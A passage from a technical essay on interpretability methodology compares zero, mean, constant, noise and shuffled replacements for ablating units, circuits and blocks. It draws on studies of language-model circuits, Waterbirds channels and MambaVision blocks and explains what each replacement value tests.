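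Even noise this strong can leave a lot of information behind. Each number in the embedding then has a correlation of only 0.32 with its original value, but GPT-2 XL uses 1,600 numbers for each token. If these varied independently, the embeddings of two tokens would typically be about 57 standard deviations apart, so noise of 3 standard deviations along the line between them would rarely make one look like the other. In principle, someone with a list of all the embeddings could still identify the token, even if the model cannot.

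Li and Janson repeated the factual experiment with a constant in place of the noisy embeddings. They chose the constant that let the model recover its answer best when they restored a component. Before any restoration, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that position recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separated the layers that seem to matter from the others more clearly than noise did.

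### Agreement between zero and the mean

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested the same chosen parts with two quite different replacement values. They studied the circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each task, they scored every part of the model on 1,000 examples and took the top 10% for each example. The circuit consisted of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) and another from single feed-forward neurons, and they used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

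Li and Subramani then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. For comparison, they zeroed a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type, and the circuits for the other five tasks. They call zero "an arbitrary value to the model", so they repeated the experiments with the mean instead. They calculated a separate mean for each position in the prompt, using altered prompts for the same task that had different answers.

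| Circuit | Extra loss compared with random parts: zero | Extra loss compared with random parts: mean | Extra loss compared with other tasks' circuits: zero | Extra loss compared with other tasks' circuits: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 56% | 59% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 11% | 14% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 49% | 49% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
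| Neurons, RelP | 50% | 45% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The first two columns of results are percentages of the model's original accuracy, and the last two are percentage points. With either replacement value, changing a circuit does more harm than changing random parts. In both cases, a circuit of components also matters about as much to other tasks as to its own, while a circuit of neurons matters mainly to its own task. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the drops in accuracy from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for components and 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on the scoring method.

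This agreement is better evidence than a match between zero and near-zero random weights, because zero and the mean can give opposite results, as they did for massive activations. If the circuits had supplied only constants, zeroing them would have done damage and substituting the mean would have done very little. Li and Subramani also applied both methods to comparison parts, giving results for all four combinations of method and units.

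The agreement would be less impressive if most of the neurons had averages close to zero, because the two replacements would then be nearly the same. This cannot be true of all the neurons, because some results did change. In the two Llama models, the extra loss from the RelP neuron circuits fell from 48% to 39% and from 49% to 36% when the mean replaced zero. An experimenter can check this by reporting how far each unit's average is from zero, compared with its standard deviation. High correlations can also arise if some circuits are so large that removing them by any method eliminates most of the accuracy.

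### A better second test for image channels

Pruning and random replacement can agree because both send the later layers an unusual value. In ResNet-50, for example, both can leave a channel stuck near the same abnormal constant. Replacing the channel's output with its average, or with its output for another picture, is a more useful second test than random replacement because the result could easily differ from that of pruning.

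On Waterbirds, replacing a channel with its average would also test whether the minority pictures are just easily disturbed. In the earlier margin example, pruning a channel took 0.3 off every picture's margin, which lowered accuracy more in the minority group. Using the average instead should preserve almost all of that 0.3. If the minority groups still lost accuracy, the network must have been using differences in the channel's output between pictures.

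The experimenter has to decide which pictures to average. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the Waterbirds training set, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect them and might be an unusual value for a waterbird on land. Giving the four groups equal weight would reduce this problem. To test for memorisation, the experimenter could replace the channel's output for each waterbird on land with its output for a different waterbird on land. This keeps what the channel usually does for the group but removes anything specific to the picture. Comparison channels would need the same treatment.

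Replacing an output with its average can itself do damage, because a network may be fragile to any change of that size at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, devised a control for this. They worked with blocks, which are much larger than units, and first replaced a block's output with its mean. They then made a second change of the same size in the same place, but shuffled it among the channels so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed.

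In the smallest MambaVision model, which has 12 such blocks, replacing one block with its mean lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled changes again did almost the same damage as the real ones, with an average difference of 0.016 points. But here the similarity is evidence against the idea that the content of any single block matters much. The test can produce a different result. In DeiT-Small, another image transformer, the real change did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one.

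Shuffling the change can also disrupt the later layers. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the mean. Shuffling moves large values into channels where values are normally small, so Kousar and Zia also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels, which does not alter the size of the change in each channel. In the smallest MambaVision model, flipping signs gave much the same results as shuffling.

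They also found that testing blocks one at a time can miss the effect of a group. Replacing all six attention blocks with their means caused a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes that preserved how the blocks' changes lined up with one another. So the content of these blocks mattered, but the network could compensate for losing any one of them.

Kousar and Zia also show that the choice of reference images can hide an effect. On larger images, the real and shuffled changes differed by an average of 0.23 points when the means were calculated at the new size. The difference disappeared when the means came from the original image size.

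### Depending on a constant

Some researchers defend zero as a replacement because removing a unit should remove everything it contributes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides an attention head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zeroing the head removes both parts, while replacing its output with the mean removes only the variation. The study uses zeroing as a test of sensitivity, not as the one correct method. In early trials, practical versions of mean replacement often failed to distinguish between groups of heads.

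Massive activations partly support this defence. Replacing them with their mean did almost no damage, and the optimal constant can do no more damage than the mean, so they would score as unimportant on Li and Janson's measure. Yet LLaMA2-7B stops working when four of them are set to zero. The model therefore depends on these constants in the same way that it depends on its trained biases.

The choice between zero and the mean therefore depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to delete a unit to save computation needs to know what happens when its output is zero, though adding its average contribution to the next layer's bias may make the deletion safe. A researcher who says that a unit recognises or remembers something needs to replace its output with the mean, which tests whether the network uses the variation in that output.

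| Zero | Mean | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | The network needs the unit's usual level, but not its variation |
| Harmful | Harmful | The network uses the variation, or both values mislead it |
| Harmless | Harmful | Zero is a normal output for the unit and the mean is not |
| Harmless | Harmless | The network doesn't need the unit, or other units compensate |

If the channels studied by You and colleagues gave the first result, they would still be sensitive, and pruning them would still reduce accuracy on the minority groups. But they could not store the network's memory of particular birds, because a constant is the same for every picture.
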